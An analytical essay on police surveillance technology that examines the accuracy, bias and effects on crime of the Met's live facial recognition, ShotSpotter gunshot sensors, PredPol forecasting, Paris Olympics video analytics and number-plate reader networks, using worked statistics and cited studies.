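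According to a privacy document cited by EPIC (2025), people can't refuse a scan, and the government keeps the data, including data on US citizens, for 15 years. EPIC, a privacy group, led a coalition that asked ICE to stop the scans, but ICE instead plans to extend them to local police. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that more than a thousand agencies could get an app that checks immigration status, and Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over 1,200 police departments in 32 states.

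## Live facial recognition on London's streets

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) uses cameras that scan everyone who walks past, whereas an ICE agent using Mobile Fortify chooses whose face to scan. The cameras compare each face with a watchlist of images that police have loaded for that day. By the Met's count, they raise a false alert for only about three in every million faces. It is much harder to find out how many people on the watchlist the cameras miss, and whether the cameras make London safer.

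### From watchlist to arrest

The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, a Reuters report, describes a deployment in Victoria, in central London, on a Monday in May 2026. Officers compile a watchlist no more than 24 hours before a deployment and delete it afterwards, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. The list has about 17,000 people on it, and most of the images are custody photographs because CCTV stills are not accurate enough. Some are suspects or fugitives. Others, such as registered sex offenders, are free but must obey court-imposed conditions, and police want to check that they do.

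The cameras usually sit on a van, and signs warn pedestrians about them. The software turns each face into a vector, as in a database search, and compares it with the vector of every face on the watchlist. If no similarity score reaches the threshold, usually 0.64, the system deletes the passer-by's face data at once. Otherwise it alerts an officer in the van. Officers on the street then decide whether to stop the person and, if they do, whether to arrest them.

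In Victoria, the first alert came within an hour. Officers questioned a man briefly and let him go because he was on the list for court restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, officers handcuffed a man in a grey hoodie and a baseball cap and took him into custody. The 11 May entry in the Metropolitan Police's deployment log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), fits this account. In 5 hours and 22 minutes, the cameras scanned an estimated 21,464 faces and produced three alerts, one of which led to an arrest.

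### What an officer could do from memory

The nearest human equivalent is an officer who studies photographs of wanted people and then watches a crowd for them. To match the cameras in Victoria, that officer would have had to know 17,498 faces and check 67 passers-by a minute for more than five hours. The software made roughly 376 million comparisons in that time.

Nobody could learn such a list in time, because the Met draws up a new one for every deployment. *How many faces do people know?* (Jenkins, Dowsett and Burton, 2018) estimated that people know about 5,000 faces on average, including those of celebrities, but people learn these over many years. Strangers' faces are also hard to match even when no memory is needed, as the tests of passport officers showed.

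People are also bad at finding things that rarely appear. For *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures resembling luggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did. In Victoria there was about one alert for every 7,000 faces. An officer would probably do worse there than the volunteers did, especially towards the end of a five-hour shift.

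The software therefore does something no officer could do, but police have never relied on memorised lists to find most suspects. They visit known addresses, follow up tips and check the names of people they stop for other reasons. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) claims that finding the same people without the cameras would take much more officer time. That is plausible, but the Met's log gives the length of each deployment but not the number of officers present, so it can't be used to compare arrests per officer-hour with those of a team serving warrants.

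### Two error rates from the same alerts

In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than 3 million faces. Jacques (2025), in *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*, gives 203 deployments and 2,077 alerts for the same period. There were 962 arrests and 10 false alerts. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were Black. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, later spoke of 12 false alerts "last year", presumably counting a different twelve months.

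Ten false alerts among 3 million faces is an error rate of about 0.0003 percent, the figure the Met publishes. Ten among 2,077 alerts is 0.48 percent, or one alert in 208. Pedestrians who want to know their chance of a false alert need the rate per face. An officer who has just received an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, and that share depends on how many listed people are in the crowd:

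$$\text{share of alerts that are wrong} = \frac{f}{f + p\,h}$$

Here $f$ is the number of false alerts per face scanned, $p$ is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist (the base rate), and $h$ is the share of those people whom the cameras recognise. In the Met's year, $f$ was 3.3 per million and $p\,h$ was about 690 per million, so 0.48 percent of alerts were false. If only one passer-by in a million had triggered a correct alert, with the same $f$, about 77 percent of alerts would have been false.

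The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, had even worse results on this measure in a trial at London stations. They scanned over 500,000 faces at a cost of about £320,000. They made no arrests directly from facial recognition and had one false match, according to *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026). The table compares this trial with the Met's results, including a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, south London. The 2026 figures are sums of the entries in the Met's log and overlap with the Croydon pilot.

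| | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Share of alerts that were false | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, year to September 2025 | Over 3 million | 2,077 | 10 | 3.3 | 0.5% | 962 |
| Met, 6 January to 16 October 2026 | About 4.6 million | About 2,880 | 17 | 3.7 | 0.6% | About 1,500 |
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | 470,000 | At least 174 | 1 | 2.1 | At most 0.6% | 173 |
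| British Transport Police, February to July 2026 | Over 500,000 | 1 | 1 | About 2 | 100% | 0 |

The station cameras were at least as accurate per face as the Met's, yet their only alert was wrong. At the Met's rate, half a million faces would have produced about 345 correct alerts, so bad luck can't explain why there were none. The transport police probably used a much shorter watchlist, or one of people who seldom pass through those stations.

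Fraser Sampson, a former surveillance camera commissioner, distinguishes the British Transport Police trial from the use of facial recognition in shops (Carter, 2026, *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*). He argues that a shop succeeds if known thieves stay away, but a police force trying to catch people has to catch some. The transport police have nevertheless extended the trial by four months and taken it into the Underground.

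The Met's own error count is also somewhat uncertain. The Met logged about 50 of its 2026 alerts as true but "unconfirmed". If all of these were wrong, the share of false alerts would rise from 0.6 to 2.3 percent, which would still be low.

### The people the cameras miss

The log records true alerts, false alerts and arrests, but not misses, where the system fails to recognise someone on the watchlist. The system deletes the face data of everyone who doesn't trigger an alert. This protects the privacy of passers-by, but it also means police can't go back and count the misses.

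To measure how often the system misses people, a tester has to put known people on a watchlist and send them past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory did this for the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. With a watchlist of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.6, the system recognised 89 percent of the volunteers. It also raised false alerts for about one person in 6,000. At that rate, there would have been roughly 500 false alerts among the Met's 3 million faces.

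The Met had 10, probably in large part because its usual threshold of 0.64 is stricter. That threshold also produces more misses, so the true miss rate in London is likely to be above 11 percent. A wanted man who notices the signs can also pull down his cap or turn into a side street, which volunteers have no reason to do.

### Whether the errors fall evenly

The Met says the laboratory found its system accurate and balanced across ethnic groups and sexes at the thresholds it uses. Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* reports a British professor's objection to the Met's claims about bias. Any such claim is hard to test because false alerts at these thresholds are extremely rare. With three false alerts per million faces, a laboratory would have to send millions of people from each group past a camera to get enough errors to compare the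 groups directly. A test with a few hundred volunteers can rule out a gross difference in error rates, but not a large relative difference between two tiny rates.

Results from the street are harder to dismiss than the Met suggests. Eight of ten false alerts were for Black people, which the Met says is a very small sample and not a statistically significant imbalance. The sample is small, and if each false alert is treated as an independent draw, it is compatible with a long-run share of Black people among false alerts of 44 to 97 percent. But only 13.5 percent of Londoners are Black, according to Computer Weekly's *Met Police to double facial recognition use amid budget cuts*, so chance is a reasonable explanation only if close to half of the people scanned were Black.

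The choice of locations explains part of the gap. Over half of the Met's 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas where the proportion of Black residents is above the London average. However, no London borough was as much as a third Black at the 2021 census, which limits how much location can explain. The watchlist may also contribute. If Black people are overrepresented in custody photographs, a Black passer-by has more potential lookalikes on the list, even if the software treats all faces equally. Whatever the cause, the effect on the person stopped is the same. The absolute risk is small for every group. Even with 600,000 Black passers-by, eight false alerts would be a rate of only 13 per million.

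### What happens to someone the cameras get wrong

In the year to September 2025, the system wrongly flagged ten people. Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. The Met says it has never arrested anyone because of a false alert, a much better record than that of the American database searches that ended in wrongful arrests. One reason may be that officers have the person in front of them, so they can compare the face with the photograph and ask for identification before anyone seeks a warrant.

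Officers' checks of a match can still go badly. In February 2024 the cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, a community worker. SE Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded fingerprint scans and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents. Thompson called the experience "intimidating". The officers seem to have trusted the software's match more than his documents, which is consistent with automation bias.

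Rowley has said that trained officers review every alert before police act. An audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, gives some reason to doubt how thorough their training is. According to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*, the auditors found in November 2026 that the Met doesn't refresh its training on the live system and keeps no official record of who has completed it. Staff also differed in how well they understood the process for reporting data breaches. The regulator made 11 recommendations on the live cameras, none of them urgent, and rated the Met's data protection controls "reasonable". It was more worried about the Met's searches of stored photographs, on which it made 18 recommendations, three of them urgent.

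Thompson and Big Brother Watch took the Met to the High Court and lost in April 2026. The judge found the Met's policy compatible with human rights law, with "clear, precise and effective safeguards", according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The case was about whether the Met may use the cameras under its current policy, not whether the policy reduces crime.

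### Crime in Croydon

The best-known evidence of an effect on crime comes from Croydon. From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met used cameras mounted on existing street furniture at both ends of the high street, with officers watching the feeds remotely. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports that police scanned 470,000 people and had one false alert. Over 60 percent of those arrested had committed their offences in Croydon. The Met also reported 10.5 percent less crime in the area than a year earlier.

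A fall in crime in one place can't show that the cameras caused it. The government says knife crime has fallen by 11 percent since the last general election, although most British streets have no such cameras. The Met chose Croydon because its crime rate was high, and places chosen after an unusually bad period tend to improve even if nobody does anything, because the bad period was partly due to chance. Each deployment also brought extra officers to the high street, who might have deterred thieves without any cameras.

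The cameras were also off most of the time. At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests correspond to about 101 hours of operation, or roughly 2 percent of the six months. The pilot could still have reduced crime if it removed a few prolific offenders, or if people didn't realise the cameras were usually off. Both are plausible, but the Met's figures don't show whether either happened.

A comparison with similar town centres that had no cameras would help to estimate the cameras' effect. If crime there fell by 8 percent over the same period, the cameras could account for at most about 2.5 percentage points of the fall in Croydon. If it rose by 3 percent, they might account for more than 13. Better still, the Met could list suitable hotspots and choose at random which ones get cameras in a given month. It made nearly 300 deployments between January and mid-October 2026, which is enough to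 do this. A larger claim in Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* has the same weakness, because a citywide fall leaves no untreated part of the city for comparison.

### Arrests gained and people scanned

The Met bases its case for the cameras on more than Croydon. They helped it arrest about 2,500 people between the start of 2024 and May 2026. According to its April figures, 24 percent of the arrests were for violence against women and girls, more than 100 were of sex offenders, and about two-thirds of those arrested had received a charge or a caution. In one case the cameras identified a convicted paedophile walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl, and he went back to prison. In another, an alert in Lewisham led officers to a convicted stalker who was using a private browsing app in breach of a court order.

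Some of these people would probably have stayed free without the cameras. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, police arrested a man who had been wanted by the courts for almost ten years for harassing a woman. Such arrests help victims and people the offender might have harmed next. Most Londoners also seem to approve. In a survey by the mayor's policing office, 85 percent supported using the cameras to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk of harming themselves.

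Big Brother Watch's main objection would apply even if the cameras never made a mistake. Police normally need some reason to take an interest in a person, but the cameras check the identity of everyone who passes. According to the Met's figures, police scan about 3,100 faces for each arrest. The Met says people who aren't flagged lose little, because the system deletes their data immediately. Campaigners answer that people behave differently when they know police can identify them, so the harm can't be measured by how long the data exists.

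This matters most at political events. On 16 May 2026 the Met used the cameras near an anti-immigration march, its first use of them at a protest. It cited intelligence about a threat to public safety and put the cameras on the approaches rather than along the route. The log shows 13,111 faces and three arrests at King's Cross that day, but it can't show whether anyone stayed at home to avoid the cameras.

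Big Brother Watch (2025) also disputes that the cameras mainly find serious criminals, because most of the people flagged in the Met's annual report were not wanted for arrest. The figures for that year support this, as 46 percent of alerts led to an arrest. In 2026 the share has been about 52 percent, while more than a third of alerts have led to no action. Some of those were presumably checks on people who were obeying their court conditions. The Met can regard such checks as useful supervision, but they also involve police stopping people who have done nothing wrong that day.

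The dispute also concerns the size of the watchlist. When the Met used 9,756 images in Westminster in 2022, the group's director called the list "a catch net". By October 2026 it had grown to more than 18,500. The survey result is of limited help here because the question named serious criminals and people wanted by the courts, while the list also includes other people.

How much the public gains depends largely on how many of those 2,500 people police would have caught anyway, and how soon. The benefit is mainly that it saves officers time if they would have found most of these people within a week, but it is much greater if many would have stayed free for years, like the man at the carnival. The Met could estimate this by comparing how long similar suspects stay at large in areas with many deployments and areas with few, but it has published no such comparison.

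### A law for the cameras

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with live facial recognition. In November 2026 the Home Office said it would introduce one, as Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reported. The plan proposes a watchdog that could suspend a force's use of the software, and tests for bias by age, sex and race. The government plans to include the rules in its Police Reform Bill. Simon Randall, head of the video privacy company Pimloc, objected that the plan doesn't yet specify who may see the data, how police may share it or how long they may keep it.

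Ben Russell, the national policing lead for facial recognition, told LBC that forces should be able to share a watchlist of high-profile offenders such as murderers and sex offenders (*Top Met cop says national facial recognition 'watchlist' would be vital*). He gave the example of a football match between teams from London and Manchester, where a London watchlist would include few of the visitors.

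Under the proposed law, police could use the cameras only where they believe wanted people could be present. With 18,500 people on the watchlist, that condition would rule out very few busy streets in London. Limiting the list, for example to people wanted for serious offences, would restrict the use of the cameras more, but it would also reduce arrests.

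## How often gunshot sensors, crime forecasts and video alerts are right

Officers in London can usually check a face recognition alert on the spot. Gunshot alerts are harder to check because police often find an empty street, which could mean that the software mistook a firework for a gun or that the shooter had left. Crime forecasts are even harder to check, since a patrol sent to the predicted place may prevent the crime. Police forces have bought gunshot sensors and forecasting software in the hope that they do better than the residents who phone in reports of gunfire and the analysts who map crime hotspots.

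### Locating a gun with microphones

ShotSpotter, sold by the American company SoundThinking, is the leading gunshot detection system. It uses about 20 acoustic sensors per square mile and works out where a bang came from by comparing the times at which it reached them. If the gun is at distance $d_i$ from sensor $i$, which hears it at time $t_i$, then for any two sensors

$$d_i - d_j = c\,(t_i - t_j)$$

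where $c$ is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. The moment of firing cancels out, so the software doesn't need to know it. Suppose sensor B hears a bang 0.58 seconds after sensor A. The gun was then about 200 metres closer to A than to B, and all the points for which that is true lie on a curve called a hyperbola. A third sensor gives a second curve, and the gun was where the two curves cross. Extra sensors help to correct for errors, such as those that arise when a sensor hears an echo instead of the direct sound.

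ShotSpotter's algorithm first picks out noises that resemble gunfire. An employee of the company then listens to each recording and decides whether to alert the police, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). The reviewers dismiss most of what the sensors pick up. Any figure for ShotSpotter's accuracy therefore measures the software and the human reviewers together.

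### What police find when they arrive

In Chicago, police answered 50,176 gunshot-sensor alerts between January 2020 and May 2021. They recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9.1 percent of all alerts and 10.9 percent of those with a recorded outcome. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that police confirmed a shooting after 8 to 20 percent of alerts, depending on the month. *Detroit Is Spending Millions on Gunshot Detection Tech* (Ramjee and Wong, 2026) counted 5,853 alerts, of which 13.6 percent led police to a firearm. Two alerts led to an arrest.

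SoundThinking objects to reading such figures as a rate of false alerts. Its *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* points out that police may find no evidence of a real shooting because gunmen pick up their shell casings and witnesses leave or refuse to talk. The company puts its false-alert rate at 0.5 percent and its overall accuracy at 97 percent. The consultancy Edgeworth Economics (2022) reviewed both figures.

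The objection is partly right, since a real shot can leave no evidence. But a false alert leaves none either, and an officer who finds nothing can't tell which it was, so a rate based only on the mistakes that people noticed will be too low. In New York, police confirmed 122 of the 940 alerts in June 2023 as shootings and classified 47 as unfounded, for example because of firecrackers. They could not decide about the other 771. If the officers judged the clear cases correctly, the share of false alerts that month was between 5 percent, which is ten times the company's figure, and 87 percent.

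Comparing alerts with 911 emergency calls can help narrow the range, because casings disappear just as easily after a resident has reported the shots. *The Impact of Gunshot Detection Technology on Gun Violence* (Piza, Mohler and colleagues, 2024) reviews two relevant studies. In St. Louis, police found ballistic evidence after about 2 percent of alerts, compared with 17 percent of calls. In Philadelphia, researchers chose at random which of 34 camera sites would get a gunshot sensor. Over eight months, police responses to gunfire around the chosen sites rose by 259 percent, but the number of confirmed shootings did not rise significantly. This suggests that most of the extra alerts were not gunfire, since some real gunfire should have left casings or victims.

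Both results suggest that a large share of alerts are false, but neither comes from the current ShotSpotter system. The St. Louis data predate the company's review centre, which opened in 2011, and another vendor supplied the Philadelphia sensors. Nobody has published a similar test of the current system.

### Shootings that residents report and sensors miss

Carr and Doleac found that only 12 percent of the gunfire incidents detected by sensors in Washington and Oakland led to a 911 call. Supporters of the technology cite this as proof that residents leave most shootings unreported. Piza and colleagues note that this conclusion depends on every alert being real. An alert with no matching 911 call could equally be a mistake.

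The sensors find some shootings that people don't report. No one had called 911 about 33 of New York's 122 confirmed shootings, or 27 percent. The true share of unreported shootings is probably higher, because a 911 call is one of the ways police confirm an alert.

They also miss some that people do report. Type Investigations (2024) describes a drive-by shooting on Chicago's South Side that August, in which two teenage boys died. There were sensors in the area, but police had no alert. New York's contract requires the system to detect 90 percent of outdoor gunfire from ordinary ammunition, and measures this with the formula

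$$\text{performance} = \frac{\text{alerts}}{\text{alerts} + \text{missed shootings}}$$

where missed shootings include those that the company wrongly dismissed. The formula treats every alert as a real shooting, so a false alert raises the score. In February 2022 the system sent 105 alerts in Manhattan and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78 percent. If it had sent another 100 alerts for fireworks, the score would have been 87 percent.

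The comparison is also uneven, because police must confirm a shooting for it to count as missed but not for an alert to count as a success. In 2022, Manhattan had 1,518 alerts and 213 missed shootings, which gives a score of 88 percent. If police confirmed between 8 and 20 percent of those alerts, as they did citywide in the months the auditors sampled, the system detected only about 36 to 59 percent of confirmed shootings. This estimate is rough, and Manhattan was the borough where the system did worst. The New York City Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* later described the contract as an incentive to over-report.

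### Response times, victims and solved cases

Police tend to reach the scene sooner after an alert than after a 911 call. In New York they arrived 3 minutes 50 seconds after an alert, compared with 5 minutes 28 seconds after a 911 call about shots outdoors. The alert figure excludes the time the company takes to review the sound, which averaged 43 seconds. Measured from the shot, the gain is therefore about 55 seconds plus however long a caller waits before dialling. The New York police say callers can hesitate for minutes, but nobody has data on this.

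Piza and colleagues used satellite tracking of patrol cars to measure how long officers took to cover the last 500 metres to reported gunfire. In Kansas City, they took an average of 267 seconds after a sensor alert and 391 seconds after a call. In Chicago, the difference was only 10 seconds. Officers also stopped closer to the reported location after an alert, by about 19 metres in Kansas City and 5 in Chicago. They were 45 percent more likely to recover a gun after a fatal shooting in areas of Chicago with sensors.

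Yet police did not solve more shootings in either city, and gun violence was no lower. Chicago's sensor areas had slightly more shootings than the comparison areas, a result Piza has since summarised as no effect. The difference is more likely to come from imperfect matching of the areas than from the sensors themselves, because the city had put them in its most violent districts.

Gunshot sensors might still save lives by getting help to victims faster. The University of Chicago Crime Lab's *Researchers* (2024), a newspaper article published weeks before Chicago's contract ended, reported that sensors help victims get rapid first aid. The researchers compared shootings near the borders of districts with and without sensors. A Star Tribune editorial quotes their finding that the share of victims who died was about 4 percentage points lower with the technology; the overall share was 17 percent.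 They put the chance that it saves about 85 lives a year at "3-in-4", which is promising but well below the usual standard of proof. An earlier study of 627 shootings in Camden, New Jersey, also reviewed by Piza and colleagues, found no significant difference in deaths. But police there drove 36 percent of victims to hospital themselves after an alert, compared with 4 percent after a call, which is a plausible way for the sensors to help.

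Responding to the sensors' alerts may delay help for other people who need the police. In *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, Topper and Ferrazares (2026) estimated this effect by using the different dates on which Chicago's police districts received the sensors. Once a district had them, dispatchers took 22 percent longer to send an officer to emergencies unrelated to gunfire, officers arrived 13 percent later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9 percent. In an earlier draft, Topper and Ferrazares (2024) estimated that police answered about 70 alerts a day, which took up 75 hours of officers' time. The delays were longest when few officers were on duty, as one would expect if the alerts caused them.

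Chicago switched its sensors off in September 2024. UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compared the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025 and found that responses to the most urgent calls became 2.4 minutes faster in areas that had lost sensors and 1.1 minutes faster elsewhere. The project's better-known figure, a gain of 4.2 minutes, compares the six months before the shutdown with the six after it. City Journal's *A Weak Justification for Dropping ShotSpotter* objects that this compares different seasons and that the city records response times unreliably. SoundThinking's *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* adds that the analysis ignores the system's purpose, which is to detect gunfire nobody reports. The nine-month comparison avoids the seasonal problem and agrees with the more careful study by Topper and Ferrazares,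 but it can't show on its own that the sensors caused the delays. Violent crime fell by 11 percent in the areas that lost sensors, which gives no sign that removing them caused a surge in violence.

The sensors may also make residents less likely to report gunfire. Michigan Public's *Detroit takes aim at ShotSpotter* (2026) describes a study in which Detroit residents' reports fell after the sensors were installed, while response times didn't measurably change. In Kansas City's sensor area, calls about shots also fell, by 22 percent. A police department could mistake this for a fall in gunfire. If residents are calling less because they rely on the sensors, police lose witnesses who might have seen the gunman's car.

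Detroit's police chief credits ShotSpotter with 256 arrests in 2025, and the city is considering bids from three companies. Chicago wants a replacement for ShotSpotter that reports incidents within 60 seconds and with 95 percent accuracy, according to WTTW News' *CPD Officers Responded Faster to 911 Calls on South, West Sides* (2026). To enforce the accuracy requirement, Chicago will need a way to decide which alerts were right. One way would be to set off fireworks and fire guns at times and places that the company doesn't know in advance.

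### Forecasting crime as if it were an earthquake

Gunshot sensors report possible gunfire just after it happens. PredPol, a program developed by researchers in California, forecast where crime would happen next. It was later renamed Geolitica, and SoundThinking took over parts of the business in 2023.

PredPol adapted a model that seismologists use for aftershocks. An earthquake makes further earthquakes nearby more likely for a while, and so does a burglary, because burglars often return to a street where they have succeeded. In the version that the researchers tested with police, the expected rate of crime in map square $n$ at time $t$ is

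$$\lambda_n(t) = \mu_n + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t - t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_n$ is the square's usual crime rate, and the sum adds a contribution from each past crime there, with $t_i$ the time of that crime. Each crime triggers $\theta$ further crimes on average, and $\omega$ sets how quickly the added risk fades. Statisticians call such a model self-exciting because each event raises the chance of more.

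In an invented example, a square has a usual rate of 0.010 burglaries a day, $\theta$ is 0.2 and $\omega$ is 0.1 per day. The day after a burglary, the expected rate is 0.028, almost three times the usual rate. A month later it has fallen to 0.011. Each day the program ranks all the squares by this rate and marks the top ones for patrol.

*Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared a crime-forecasting model with crime analysts at police forces in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. The map squares the model picked contained 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as those picked by the analysts, who used their usual hotspot maps and intelligence. In Los Angeles, patrols were randomly assigned each day to follow one forecast or the other. They reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent when they used the model's forecasts and had no significant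 effect when they used the analysts'.

In this fair comparison, the model outperformed professional analysts, much as Meehl's formulas outperformed clinicians. However, several of the researchers had a financial interest in PredPol, and the trial tested only short-term forecasts for small areas. It didn't score other work that analysts do, such as noticing that one person had committed a series of burglaries.

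A later test seems to contradict the result. *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (Sankin and Mattu, 2023), published by the news organisation The Markup, examined 23,631 Geolitica predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, from 2018. Fewer than 100 of them, or under half a percent, matched a crime of the predicted type that was later reported. The journalists used predictions for places that police had not patrolled, so the company couldn't argue that patrols had deterred the crimes.

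Mohler and colleagues reported how much crime each set of forecasts caught, while The Markup reported how often a forecast came true. A program can do well on the first test and badly on the second. In a hypothetical town with 2,000 squares and two crimes a day, a program marks 20 squares every day. Squares picked at random would contain 1 percent of the crimes, and the program's squares contain 5 percent, so it does five times better than chance. But 5 percent of two crimes a day is an average of one crime every ten days. Over those ten days the program marks 200 squares, and no crime happens in 199 of them.

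A program can therefore beat the analysts and still be wrong over 99 percent of the time, because burglary is rare in any one small square on any one day. The Plainfield result shows that an officer learns little from the forecast, though not that an analyst would have done better. A Plainfield captain told The Markup that his department had hardly used the software before dropping it.

### When the forecast writes its own evidence

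Both tests also rely on recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look. Suppose two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 11 offences in one and 10 in the other. A program sends the patrol to the first. The officers see an offence there and record it, so the count is now 12 to 10, and the program sends them back the next day. The gap in the records keeps growing although actual crime is equal in both neighbourhoods.

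Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, applied PredPol's published method to drug offences recorded by police in Oakland. The method would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimates based on a health survey suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. PredPol responded that it didn't forecast drug crime and used offences such as burglary, which victims usually report themselves. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, studied how police record crime where the program sends them, which leads the program to send them there again. They showed mathematically that victims' reports weaken this loop but don't remove it as long as officers' own discoveries also enter the data. They proposed giving less weight to offences found in places where the program had already sent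 police.

The harm is better supported by theory than by field evidence. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) reanalysed the Los Angeles trial and found no significant difference in the ethnic make-up of arrests between days when police used the model's forecasts and days when they used the analysts'. But the analysts' maps also draw on police records, so both sets of forecasts could share a bias. The comparison also covers only months, and a feedback loop might take years to develop.

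### Seeing the present and predicting the future

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) criticises the use of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they will do. Place-based crime forecasting falls outside the paper's definition of predictive optimization because it directs patrols and doesn't judge a named person, but several of the paper's objections apply to it. The most basic is that some outcomes are hard to predict with any amount of data.

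Predicting a burglary is harder than matching faces because the burglary hasn't happened yet. Whether someone breaks into a house on Thursday may depend on an argument on Wednesday or a window left open, and no database contains either. In face recognition, the answer already exists, and good photographs contain most of the evidence needed to find it. Developers can therefore improve the results with sharper pictures and more training examples, as the field's rapid progress shows.

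Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams detailed records on thousands of American families, covering a child's life from birth to age nine, and asked them to predict outcomes at 15, such as school grades and eviction. The best machine learning models were only slightly more accurate than a simple formula with four variables. Formulas may well beat experts at such tasks, but if the experts predict poorly, even a much more accurate formula can leave most of the outcome unexplained.

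Wang and colleagues note that an accurate forecast of an outcome is not evidence that the planned response will improve it. Police who know where burglaries are likely could send a patrol or pay for better locks, but the forecast doesn't help them choose. The fall in crime in Los Angeles is therefore more useful evidence than the model's accuracy, though it comes from a single trial.

### Video alerts at the Paris Olympics

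Software that analyses security camera video also detects events as they happen, which should be easier than forecasting them. In 2023 France legalised a trial of this software for the 2024 Olympics. The software could alert staff to eight kinds of event, including intrusions, dense crowds and abandoned objects, but the law banned face recognition. Paris police and the city's transport operators used it on some of their cameras.

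The government's evaluation committee, chaired by the senior judge Christian Vigouroux, reported in early 2025 that performance varied greatly with the event, the operator and the camera position. The software did well at spotting people in forbidden areas and people or vehicles going the wrong way. It was less reliable at detecting crowd movements and at judging crowd density, because it had trouble counting many people close together. It did badly at detecting abandoned objects. Of the 270 abandoned-object alerts that the national railway, SNCF, received, 62 percent were false and only 21 alerts were useful to staff. The rest presumably showed real objects that needed no action.

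These differences make sense. To detect an intrusion, the software has to find a person and check whether they have crossed a line on the image. A bag is abandoned only if its owner isn't coming back, which the software can't see in the image and partly has to predict. A guard might guess better by noticing that the bag belongs to a man buying coffee.

The committee's figures from the trial compare alerts with what staff then found, so they don't show how much more operators noticed with the program than they would have without it. One person watching dozens of screens surely misses a great deal, so even a mediocre program could be worth having to detect intrusions.

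Parliament voted in 2025 to extend the trial, but the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it was unrelated to the transport safety law that contained it. A later law for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps extended the trial to the end of 2027.

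## Monitoring a whole population with number-plate readers, cameras and linked records

A number-plate reader photographs passing vehicles and reads their plates, a task most people could do perfectly well. This is much easier than detecting gunshots or forecasting crime, where a system is only useful if it is right often enough to justify sending a patrol. Plate readers are valuable to the police because a network of them records nearly every vehicle that passes thousands of places, day and night. Software with this coverage can follow millions of people at once without being more accurate than a detective.

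### What one network does in a day

The UK police's automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) network has over 18,000 cameras, which together send in over 90 million plate readings a day, according to its data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service (NAS) and National ANPR Strategic Platform (NASP)* (2025). An average camera reads about 5,000 plates a day, or one every 17 seconds. A person could just about write them down at that rate, at least outside rush hour, but covering one camera around the clock would take three people on eight-hour shifts. Covering the whole network would take 54,000 people a day, or about 90,000 employees if each worked 220 days a year.

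Somebody would then have to search the notebooks. At one second per entry, searching a single day's records for one car would take 25,000 hours, while a computer with an indexed database can do it almost at once.

The Register's *Police have more than 10,000 ANPR cameras* (2010) reported that 10,502 cameras in England and Wales took 10 to 14 million readings a day. The number of cameras has since risen by about 70 percent, and daily readings have grown more than sixfold.

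When a network of plate readers records every passing car, police can look up where a car was last Tuesday, even if nobody suspected the driver at the time. A detective has to choose a car before following it, but can learn things a plate reader can't record, such as whom the driver meets.

Adding cameras along a route also makes up for missed readings, because each camera is another chance to read the plate. If each camera read a hypothetical 80 percent of plates correctly, one camera would miss one car in five, but five in a row would all miss the same car only about once in 3,000 trips. This assumes that each miss is independent of the others, which might not be true if, for example, the plate is covered in mud.

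### Misreads and solved crimes

The largest American network belongs to Flock Safety, founded in 2017. According to Wikipedia, Flock says it scans vehicles over 20 billion times a month in more than 5,000 communities. That is roughly seven times as many scans a day as in the UK. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that about 7,000 of the more than 17,000 US police agencies are customers. Flock doesn't disclose how many cameras it has, but Capital Analytics Associates' *Flock cameras, public safety and use of AI* puts the number at about 120,000.

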